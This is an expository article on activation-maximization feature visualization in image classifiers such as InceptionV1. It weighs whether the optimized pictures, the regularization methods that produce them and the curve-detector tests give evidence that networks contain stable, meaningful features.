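# Activation-maximization feature visualization in vision networks as evidence for stable features

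## Neurons, directions and what would make a feature stable

Activation maximization is a method for studying a trained neural network by searching for an input that makes one chosen part of it respond as strongly as possible. When the network processes images, the result is a picture. Both the picture and the practice of making such pictures are commonly called "feature visualization". From 2017 on, one group of researchers used these pictures, together with several other tests, to study an image classifier called InceptionV1. They argued that the network contains meaningful features, that later layers reuse them, and that similar features appear in other networks. The pictures are striking, and it is easy to overestimate how much of that argument they support.

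### A convolutional network and its layers

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, with layers of neurons in between. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, and in most image networks a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final scores, but nobody specifies what a neuron in the middle layers should respond to.

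In a convolutional network, a filter is a small set of weights that does the same calculation at every position in the image. Its activations form a grid called a channel. A channel that responds to a curve in the top left corner will respond to the same curve in the bottom right.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers with weights, takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and sorts images into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. Researchers who study its internals call the early layers conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. Nine "mixed" layers follow: mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Each mixed layer runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs. Towards the end of the network, the grid gets coarser and the number of channels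 grows. For example, mixed3b has 28 × 28 positions and 480 channels, while mixed5b has 7 × 7 positions and 1,024 channels. "3b:379" means channel 379 of mixed3b.

Strictly speaking, a neuron is one channel at one position, so mixed3b has 376,320 neurons. Researchers studying InceptionV1 usually call each channel a neuron or unit, because the weights are the same at every position, and so count 480 in mixed3b.

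At any one position, mixed3b produces 480 activations, which form a vector, h(x), in a 480-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. For weights v, its activation is v · h(x), the sum of each neuron's activation times its weight. A single neuron is the simplest case, with weight 1 on its own axis and 0 on the rest. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which are a basis for English but show far less of what English can express than words do.

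Evidence is mixed on whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) cite one earlier study in which random directions looked as meaningful as neurons and another in which neurons looked more meaningful. In their own experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. They also found that adding directions can give sensible results. When they optimized an image for the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black and white mosaic. But they said they had almost no clue how to identify the meaningful directions.

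### Searching for the strongest response

Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron, channel or direction when the network receives the image x. Activation maximization looks for

x* = argmax a(x), over all possible inputs x.

The usual procedure holds the network's weights fixed and starts from random noise. It computes the gradient, that is, how a small change to each pixel would alter a(x), and moves the image a small step in that direction:

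x_new = x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

where ε is the step size. It repeats this until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed. Training uses the same kind of calculation, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, with the added condition that x have a fixed norm (roughly, a fixed overall contrast). The condition matters most in the first layer, where the response before any nonlinearity is a linear function of the pixels, so doubling the contrast would double the response. With the norm fixed, the best input for a first-layer unit is proportional to its filter. Neuroscientists had long searched for the preferred stimuli of living cells in much the same way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature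 Visualization*, cite the example of Hubel and Wiesel, who showed a cat many images and found a cell that fired for edges at one orientation.

An alternative is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep the ones with the highest a(x). This is the same maximization over a finite set. Nguyen and colleagues note that this method needs many images for every unit, that the most informative images may not be in the collection, and that a person still has to work out what the strongly activating images have in common. Real images also don't separate what activates a unit from what happens to appear with it. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch. An optimizer can separate the two because it adds only what raises the activation, and this is the main reason to use synthetic images.

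Dataset search, however, has the more important advantage here. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that a dataset contains images that activate a unit strongly, moderately and barely, whereas optimization generally gives a single extreme example.

Maximizing a(x) alone has two further weaknesses. First, it tends to produce unreadable noise, so legible pictures depend on extra constraints, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cautions that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside biases. Second, nothing in a(x) makes the picture specific to its unit. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the category "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well. Erhan and colleagues had checked for this in their own small networks by feeding each unit's optimal pattern to other units, and found that the patterns were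 mostly specific to their own units.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put the larger argument into three claims:

- Features: these are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Circuits: weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand just as rigorously.
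- Universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues called their three claims about networks "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biology kept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong. Some of the claims about networks could likewise be true and others false. Olah and colleagues thought that if universality were false, researchers could still study circuits but would have to focus on a few important models, with no guarantee that the lessons would apply to the next one. In 2020, they described their evidence for universality as anecdotal.

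They also acknowledged that the field was divided. Some researchers took the existence of meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others suspected that the known examples had been misread or that image networks rely mainly on texture. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because a dog-fur detector and a dog detector will both respond to most photographs of dogs.

The essay's loosest definition of a feature is any number that can be computed from the input. Every direction in a layer meets that definition, which would make the features claim trivial. The claim is about *meaningful* features, which respond, even if noisily, to "an articulable property of the input", such as a curve or a floppy ear. Below, "feature" means a direction whose activation tracks a property that someone can state. A pure feature responds to only one such property, while a polysemantic feature responds to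 several unrelated ones, like unit 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on whether the things it responds to are related, not on how different the images look. The essay counts a unit that fires for both left-facing and right-facing dog heads as a detector of one thing, even though the two arrangements of pixels are quite different. Calling cats and cars "unrelated", and left and right heads related, is a human judgement. That judgement seems fair enough for these two examples, but relying on it is a weakness in the definition, because less obvious cases will depend on who is judging.

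### Four kinds of stability

If a feature is something real in the network, it ought to hold still when the researcher changes how they look at it. There are at least four ways to change that, and so four things that "stable" might mean:

- Across runs: repeated optimization, from other starting images or with other settings, keeps producing pictures of the same thing. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, and most of them led to roughly the same pattern.
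- Across strengths: one description fits the inputs that activate the unit weakly as well as those that activate it strongly. According to Olah and colleagues, images that moderately activate InceptionV1's curve detectors generally show less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
- Across networks: separately trained networks contain the same feature. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network next to those of InceptionV1.
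- Across decompositions: the feature survives when researchers split the layer into directions in another way. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set) and recovered directions that closely match the known curve neurons.

Repeating the optimization tests only the first of these, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from seeing the runs converge. Erhan and colleagues were surprised by the convergence and concluded that the common pattern was a good description of what the unit does. They also reported that the runs no longer settled on one pattern when the image patches were 20 × 20 pixels instead of 12 × 12. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues described convergence as a nuisance. They pointed out that a unit may respond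 to several kinds of input, such as human faces and lion faces, and that an optimizer that keeps arriving at similar images will hide some of them.

The second reading looks safer because a neuron can respond to different things below its maximum activation. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, examined neurons of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, over their whole range of activation. Neuron 136 in the network's last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Activation maximization should produce something like snow for this neuron, and could do so on every run without showing that the neuron also responds to dog-like animals.

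One might reply that the weak responses hardly matter. Oikarinen and Weng tested this by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring, image by image, how much the network's accuracy and loss changed. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one had activated the neuron, and worked out what share of the neuron's total effect came from the top of the ranking:

| Images counted, strongest first | First layer | Last block | Average over all neurons |
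|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 most strongly activating images account for about seven or eight times their proportional share of the effect, but they are so few that almost 99% of it comes from other images. The measure probably overstates the effect of weakly activating images somewhat, because it adds up helpful and harmful changes without regard to sign, and many tiny, accidental shifts in loss accumulate over tens of thousands of images. Even after a generous correction for this, most of a neuron's effect would lie outside the range that activation maximization explores.

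Neuron 136 may be an unusually clean case. Neuron 140 in the same block responds to birds across nearly its whole activation range, though the kind of bird varies with activation strength. Some of the drift may also come from the limits of the image collection. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), their earlier method for describing neurons automatically, the descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related. Colours held up better than complex concepts. The paper notes that the image collection holds few examples of each complex concept, so suitable images may have run out further down the ranking.

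Instability across runs can also make a coherent unit look incoherent. The first picture for unit 4a:143 of InceptionV1 suggests the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized for several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, a description that covers all the pictures. The real images broadly fit this description too, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

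Whether a feature counts as stable depends on whether the image or its description has to stay the same. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximization to a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region associated with faces, restarts gave visibly different but still face-like images. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so keeping only the top-scoring image from several runs may discard a more face-like one.

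A close match between units in two networks does not prove that both contain the same feature, since one unit might detect fur and the other dogs. Olah and colleagues warned that two features can be highly correlated and still differ in important ways.

Changing the decomposition can split a neuron into separate features. Unit 3b:359 responds to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each orientation, plus a leftover double-curve detector that shrank as Gorton raised the penalty that keeps the number of active directions low. The two single-curve detectors were more stable than the neuron, but how completely they separated depended on that penalty, which the experimenter has to choose.

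## Making a legible image for one channel of InceptionV1

Channel 143 of layer mixed4a detects fur, and its first picture looked like the top of a dog's head. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made pictures like this one by starting from random noise and adjusting the image over 2,560 steps. Simply increasing the channel's activation would have produced a different kind of noise. The picture is readable because they also chose exactly what to maximize, how to disturb the image during the process and which coordinates to search in. Those choices also shape the picture, which limits what it can show about the channel.

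### Choosing a number to maximize

The search needs a single number to increase. Mixed4a produces a 14 × 14 grid of activations for every channel, and *Feature Visualization* lists five candidates, two of them at the output end of the network:

| Objective | Number to increase |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations, added up over all positions |
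| Layer ("DeepDream") | The squares of all activations in the layer, added up |
| Class logit | The score for one category before the final softmax |
| Class probability | The score for one category after the softmax |

Most pictures in the article, and most later pictures of InceptionV1, use the channel objective. This objective increases each time the pattern appears at another position, so the image tends to fill with copies. Because this happens for any channel, repeated eyes or curls are weak evidence that the channel responds to groups of them. The layer objective uses squared activations. The gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation itself, so each step strengthens whatever the layer already responds to most.

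The softmax turns the logits a₁, a₂, … into probabilities sₖ = exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). Probability seems the more natural thing to maximize, yet logits give better pictures. The usual explanation is that an image can gain probability for "dog" by lowering the evidence for everything else, without looking more like a dog. Nguyen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the gradient:

∂sₖ/∂x = sₖ (∂aₖ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x)

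With 1,000 classes, sₖ starts near 0.001, and this factor shrinks the whole gradient. Maximizing log sₖ removes the factor while keeping the competition between classes. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried a similar reformulation and saw no improvement, so it remained unclear whether the change helps. The problem doesn't affect 4a:143, a channel in the middle of the network whose activation doesn't pass through a softmax.

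### Why the plain step gives noise

If each step only adds a small multiple of the pixel gradient to the image, the result is a fine, meaningless pattern that strongly activates the network. Tuning the step size doesn't fix this. Longer runs bring out some of what the unit detects, but noise still dominates. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that people can't recognize as anything.

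The layers that shrink the grid are part of the cause. InceptionV1's first filter is seven pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, so pixels along a row alternate between being covered by four placements of the filter and by three. In two dimensions, a pixel is covered by 16, 12 or 9 placements. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from all the placements that cover it, so, other things being equal, some pixels get a stronger gradient than their neighbours, in a regular grid. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven because it keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and the backward calculation sends the whole gradient to that position. The resolution halves four times between the 224-pixel image and mixed4a's 14 × 14 grid, and *Feature Visualization* shows that each strided convolution or pooling layer creates its own checkerboard pattern in the gradient.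 Repeatedly adding this gradient to the image builds up the same pattern there.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admit that this explanation is only partial. They also thought the "noise" was closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs, often slightly altered photographs, that make a network give a wrong answer. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that networks may classify partly by fine patterns that people don't notice. If so, the noise contains patterns the network uses, and a method that removes the noise also removes some of those patterns.

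### Three ways to suppress the noise

*Feature Visualization* arranges the remedies on a scale from no regularization to a search through real images, with three families of methods in between.

A frequency penalty directly discourages fine detail. The search maximizes a(x) − λR(x) instead of a(x) alone. R might be the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, because blurring weakens waves in the image more as their frequency increases. Both methods also weaken sharp edges, which consist of high frequencies too. A bilateral filter, which blurs but preserves edges, helps a little. The penalty is still a poor fit for a channel like 4a:143, because fur is itself a fine texture.

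Random transformations suppress noise less directly. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount, so that over many steps the search maximizes the average of a(τ(x)) over transformations τ. If the image contains a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps its dark and light squares, and a gradient that strengthened the pattern before the shift now weakens it. A curve thirty pixels long hardly changes under the same shift, so its gradients add up. Even small shifts are very effective, especially when combined with some control on high frequencies.

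Learned priors go furthest. One method that Nguyen and colleagues describe first trains a generator G, a network that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into something like an ImageNet photograph. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

h_new = h + ε · ∂a(G(h))/∂h

Optimization can now reach only images that the generator can produce. The results are far more lifelike than those of the other two families, but it is hard to tell which parts of an image came from the network under study and which from the generator.

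Nguyen and colleagues checked whether their generator was overriding the network, and found less evidence of this than one might fear. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, and the pictures for its units came out in the swapped colours. They also generated images to make a captioning system output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the system still reported one, which confirmed that the generated images had revealed a quirk of the captioning system. These cases show that the generator doesn't determine everything in the pictures, but they don't show whether a particular detail, such as feathers or eyes, came from the unit being visualized.

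### Searching in other coordinates

The InceptionV1 pictures use no learned prior. They combine random transformations with a change of coordinates, which optimization specialists call preconditioning.

Any image is a sum of waves, from low frequencies that form broad gradations of light to high frequencies that form fine detail. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave, so the program can adjust these strengths instead of pixels and measure each on its own scale. The image is then x = Sz, where z holds the numbers the program adjusts and S holds the scales. The formula omits the Fourier transform because it only rotates the coordinates. For example, with just two waves, a low frequency with scale 1 and a high frequency with scale 0.1, S = diag(1, 0.1). If the gradient with respect to the image is g = (1, 3), increasing the high frequency would raise the activation three times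 as fast as increasing the low one.

A plain step moves the image along (1, 3) and adds mostly fine grain. In the new coordinates, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to z as Sᵀg = (1, 0.3). Moving z along that direction changes the image by

SSᵀg = (1, 0.03).

The high-frequency part has fallen from three times the low-frequency part to 3% of it. Every image is still reachable, and the maxima of a(x) have not moved. The high-frequency part can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing that way, but it now takes a hundred steps to grow as much as it would have in one.

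The scales are based on photographs and are meant to give all frequencies equal energy after the program divides by them. In natural images, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a scale of 0.1 would suit a wave ten times as fine as one with scale 1. The arithmetic above assumes plain gradient ascent, but the published recipe uses Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each coordinate's step to the recent size of its gradient. Adam's first step would move both coordinates of z by the same amount and so change the image in proportion to (1, 0.1). The low frequency would still change more than the high one, but by a smaller factor than under plain gradient ascent.

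Colours also need to be decorrelated, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph mostly rise and fall together and the Fourier transform does not remove this correlation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured the colour correlations in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of factoring a table of correlations, to find colour coordinates that vary independently. An optimization step in these coordinates changes brightness more readily than it produces lurid hues.

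*Feature Visualization* leaves undecided whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The activation kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not yet converged. But with all the other regularizers switched off, the new coordinates alone seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The distinction matters less in practice than it seems, because the activation has many local maxima, the scales influence which one the search approaches, and every search stops at some point. The number of steps therefore also affects the picture.

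### The 2017 recipe

For 4a:143, then, the program starts from random values of z and takes 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in the Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. At every step it computes the image from z and then does the following, in this order:

1. It pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels.
3. It rescales the image by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
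4. It rotates the image by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, again at random.
5. It shifts the image a second time, by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the padding away.

The program runs the transformed image through the network, backpropagates the gradient through the transformations and the Fourier transform to z, and repeats. After the last step, it shows the image without the transformations.

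The article uses the same settings for nearly every picture. If 4a:143 yields fur and another channel yields curls under the same regularizers, the regularizers can't explain the difference. They could still explain what all the pictures share, such as their smoothness or their typical range of colours.

### Forcing several pictures apart

Restarts often converge on similar images and may hide part of what a channel responds to, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them.

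They borrowed the measure of difference from artistic style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. For each image they computed a Gram matrix G, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j fires in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ_{x,y} layerₙ[x, y, i] · layerₙ[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix keeps no record of where anything is. Two images of the same fur in different corners have nearly the same matrix, and swapping the corners earns no reward. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images a and b, written out as long vectors:

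C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Each fraction is a cosine similarity. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the cosines lie between 0 and 1. Four images make twelve ordered pairs, so C ranges from −12, when all four have the same texture, to 0, when no two share any combination of channels. The search maximizes C together with the channel's activation.

For 4a:143, the diversity term removed the eyes from some pictures and left the fur. For 4a:97 it produced four different curvy patterns, and for channel 9 of mixed5a it produced several kinds of ball. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that the term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. It can also divide things unnaturally, since nothing in the term favors putting footballs in one picture and golf balls in another. Nguyen and colleagues ask the more basic question of how different the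 images should be, and by what measure. Nobody has a principled answer, so the weight on C partly determines how varied a channel appears. Features that appear in all the pictures are better evidence about the channel than features that vary, because they remain even though the diversity term penalizes similarity.

### Newer networks and the magnitude constraint

The recipe works on InceptionV1 and on VGG, another early classifier, but does badly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them through an operation called attention. They made ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the 2017 coordinates and averaged the strength of each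 frequency. The pictures had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs have. This excess didn't appear with VGG or the much older LeNet.

Fel and colleagues suspect that favouring the low frequencies is not enough in very deep networks. In the two-wave example, this could happen if the gradient were (1, 300) instead of (1, 3). The step in the image would again be (1, 3), and the grain would return.

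Their own method, called MACO, makes this impossible. Each Fourier component is a complex number re^{iφ}, where the magnitude r is the strength of the wave and the phase φ fixes where its crests fall. MACO sets every r to its average over a collection of natural images and lets the search change only φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), with r held fixed,

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. However steep the gradient, no step can add high-frequency energy. The choice of phase over magnitude has a basis in psychology, since people recognize objects mainly by phase. With the constraint in place, Fel and colleagues needed only 256 steps and two disturbances per step: a little random noise, and a random crop covering about a quarter of the image.

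In a study with 174 participants, the MACO pictures helped people judge which of two partly covered photographs would activate an output unit more. The pictures from the 2017 method gave no significant advantage over having no picture at all. Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of MACO one after another, on a transformer called FlexiViT, and this second test says more about what the pictures are:

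| Version | Distance from real photographs (FID; lower is closer) | Class logit |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| … without its transparency mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| … and without random crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| … and without added noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| 2017 method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| … without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The transparency mask hides regions that the search hardly changed. The logit falls as the pictures come closer to photographs, and the most lifelike versions reach less than half of what the search can reach with the disturbances switched off. The picture that a reader sees therefore doesn't strictly maximize activation, because its makers chose to give up some activation for a more lifelike picture.

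The magnitude constraint also has a drawback, because it gives the image for a unit that responds to dense, fine stripes exactly as much fine detail as the image for a unit that responds to clear sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the natural spectrum, particularly if the network has learned something spurious, and that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation.

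### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes the network's activations on a new image resemble those on 50 reference images, instead of maximizing an activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a channel inside the network, they are the 64-pixel patches that activate it most.

The comparison ignores position because it sorts each channel's activations first. Suppose a channel has activations (4, 0, 5, 4) at four positions of the new image and (0, 3, 0, 1) on a reference image. Sorting gives (0, 4, 4, 5) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and the loss is the mean squared difference, (0 + 16 + 9 + 4)/4 = 7.25. The search lowers this loss over many channels in several layers. A photograph of one dog has strong "ear" activations in only a few places, so an image tiled with ears has a high loss, and the repetition typical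 of the channel objective disappears.

To check the pictures with an outside judge, Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. These are the percentages of pictures that CLIP assigned to the right ImageNet class:

| Network visualized | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
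| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/32 (transformer) | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

These differences are large, but they measure how recognizable the pictures are. For class pictures, the standard VITAL loss contains no term for the class unit. A VITAL picture of "candle" reflects the activations that 50 photographs of candles produce in the network's layers, so it is not surprising that CLIP recognizes a candle. The network classifies 99.9% of the ResNet50 pictures correctly, so they do activate the right unit, but they may not show what the unit depends on. On the scale in *Feature Visualization*, this method is close to the dataset end, where pictures look natural but misleading correlations return.

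Görgün and colleagues deal with some of those correlations when they visualize inner channels. Many reference patches for a beak-detecting channel may contain grass, and plain matching would copy the grass. They therefore weight each earlier activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the channel's response. They compared the results for 90 units of ResNet50 with the 50 real images that activate each unit most. VITAL's pictures activated the units slightly more than those images did. The pictures from MACO and the 2017 method activated them less, even though both methods are meant to maximize activation.

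Differences in implementation may explain part of it. In the same paper, ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO pictures made for its own classes. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the MACO pictures the group made for a related network, ResNetV2. The two networks differ, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. Results from one group's rerun of another's method need some caution, as does any conclusion that depends on a single implementation.

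Zhu and Cangelosi ran one Fourier method with 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on the transformer ViT-B/16. For the class "ladybug", the pictures from all four networks had red and black spots. Those from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, tended to repeat whole insects, while the transformer's were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuseness to attention, which combines information from the whole image. The spectrum that Fel and colleagues measured suggests instead that this kind of search works poorly on transformers. VITAL's recognizable pictures for ViT-L/16 also fit that explanation, although its reference photographs would help with any network. Zhu and Cangelosi compared the pictures by eye, and their experiment can't show whether the pictures differ because the networks differ or because the method suits some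 networks better than others. Nguyen and colleagues had foreseen this problem, since networks of different depth often need different settings, so the settings change along with the network.

### What the image prior contributes

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* puts the regularizer's influence into a formula. Maximizing s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation, is the same as finding the most probable image under

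π(x) ∝ exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor acts like a prior, an assumption about which images are likely regardless of the unit. A smoothness penalty, for instance, corresponds to assuming that smooth images are likely. The visualization is the image that maximizes the product of the two factors, and it doesn't show which factor a given detail came from. Nguyen and colleagues had already interpreted older regularizers this way in 2019. In their account, shrinking the pixel values a little at each step corresponds to a Gaussian prior over images, and using no regularizer corresponds to treating all images as equally likely.

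The newer paper adds that the peak of a distribution can be quite unlike its typical samples. For example, if images are made of independent Gaussian noise around mid-grey, the most probable image is plain grey, yet no sample looks like that. With 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, a typical sample lies about 388 standard deviations from the grey image. Similarly, an optimized image can activate the unit extremely strongly and still resemble none of the images that normally activate it.

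The proposed remedy is to sample images instead of searching for a maximum. The samples are drawn with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(βs(x)), where p is a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise), s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly the activation is weighted. The experiment used 100 features of the vision network DINOv3 and compared the methods at similar activation levels. Four people who didn't know which method had made which images rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92 and the MACO images 1.92.

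That is a gain in clarity, though it comes from a small pilot study. The prior still influences the images, because the diffusion model is itself a learned prior and a far stronger one than a smoothness penalty. The paper concedes that such a prior may favour natural-looking results and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The prior is now explicit and the viewer sees several samples, which are improvements, but a convincing detail may still come from the generator, as with any learned prior.

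### What stays the same from run to run

The easiest way to test stability is to change the random seed. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* gives a recent and unusually complete record of such a test, on a model of brain responses rather than a classifier. The study searched for still images that raise the predicted activity of one brain region above the average of the rest. It used five seeds for each of seven regions, under identical settings.

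Within each region, the runs produced the same general kind of image. The images for the face area were all face-like, though some were much easier to read than others. For an area associated with motion, all five images showed streaks like those in a photograph of a fast-moving object. The five runs for an area associated with places agreed most closely, all producing a field of parallel lines. The study does not identify these lines as a scene or a building. So runs can be very consistent without producing anything a person can name.

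The face result is weaker because the published grid replaces one of its five face images with the clearest face the method had ever produced, and because the experimenters knew in advance what each region should prefer. The images also reflect the model's predictions and are not direct evidence about brains, let alone about the channels of an image classifier. The best face image raised the predicted activity of the face area to 0.339, while the one real portrait in the test reached 0.080.

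Runs that differ only in their seed share the same regularizer, coordinates and number of steps, so anything they have in common may come from those settings. Changing the settings is a harder test, and the results are less consistent. When the TRIBE v2 study allowed colour, the activation for faces barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.343, and the face remained recognizable, but pink and green high-frequency texture covered it. Görgün and colleagues made pictures of the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, with and without relevance weights. The picture made without the weights shows a whole mushroom, while the one made with them shows only the cap and the colour of the spores. Both are plainly of a mushroom, but they support different statements about what the network uses. Görgün and colleagues describe the choice between them as a trade-off between ease of interpretation and faithfulness to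 the network.

The subject of a picture, such as fur, a face or a mushroom, thus seems fairly robust to changes of seed and often to changes of method. Layout, colour, the number of copies and the completeness of an object are much less robust. A claim that a channel detects fur relies only on the subject, whereas a claim that it detects the top of a dog's head, with two eyes above a downward curve, would also rely on less robust details such as layout.

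### Tuning the method until the pictures look right

An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainable AI, raises a broader objection. The program adjusts pixels until the activation is high, but researchers have also spent years adjusting the program, keeping only the changes that made the pictures more intelligible to them. We should therefore expect intelligible pictures whether or not the network's units are intelligible.

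The essay compares this to a familiar problem in psychology. An experimenter who tries one analysis after another until a result becomes significant hasn't tested the hypothesis. In feature visualization, the trained network corresponds to the data, the visualization method to the analysis, and the feeling that a picture makes sense to the significance threshold. The essay argues that this kind of search is acceptable as exploration and may well bring out the most intelligible part of what a unit does, but that the pictures can't confirm that units learn features people can understand.

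The objection seems right about the general claim, and later work has strengthened it. Figures from Fel and colleagues show how much less activation the readable versions produce. Newer methods are also scored on how closely their images resemble photographs and how well CLIP recognizes them, so the scoring now favors sensible-looking pictures. Images of random directions often look interpretable too, which is another warning sign. Either many random directions in a trained network carry meaning, or the method can make almost anything look meaningful, and the pictures alone don't show which.

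The objection is weaker against comparisons between channels. Nobody tuned the 2017 settings separately for 4a:143, and the same settings produce fur for that channel and balls for channel 9 of mixed5a. Selecting a method for its legible pictures would favour legible pictures in general, but it wouldn't determine which channel's picture shows fur. A picture's content is therefore some evidence about its channel, enough to suggest a hypothesis that other tests can refute. The first such test for 4a:143, looking at real images, found the furry-looking spoon. The curve detectors in mixed3b went through a much longer series of tests.

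## Curve detectors and the seven tests applied to them

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten units, including channel 3b:379, that each respond to curves at a different orientation. Chris Olah and his five coauthors on *Zoom In* expected to understand this family in about a week but spent months on it.

Curves were a practical choice. Most researchers accept that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, while many doubt that later layers contain detectors for ears or faces. Curve detectors fall somewhere in between. A program can draw as many curves as an experiment needs, and the detectors are only a few layers above the pixels, so a person can trace every connection back to the image.

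A curve detector here means a unit that responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels. Units for circles, spirals or S-curves make use of curves but don't count, and neither do units for straight lines or sharp corners. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the ten units fit this description:

| Test | What the researchers examine | Role of the optimized image |
|---|---|---|
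| 1. Feature visualization | The image that activates the unit most | It is the evidence |
| 2. Dataset examples | Photographs at every level of activation | Sets the standard for labelling them |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Drawn curves, lines and corners | None |
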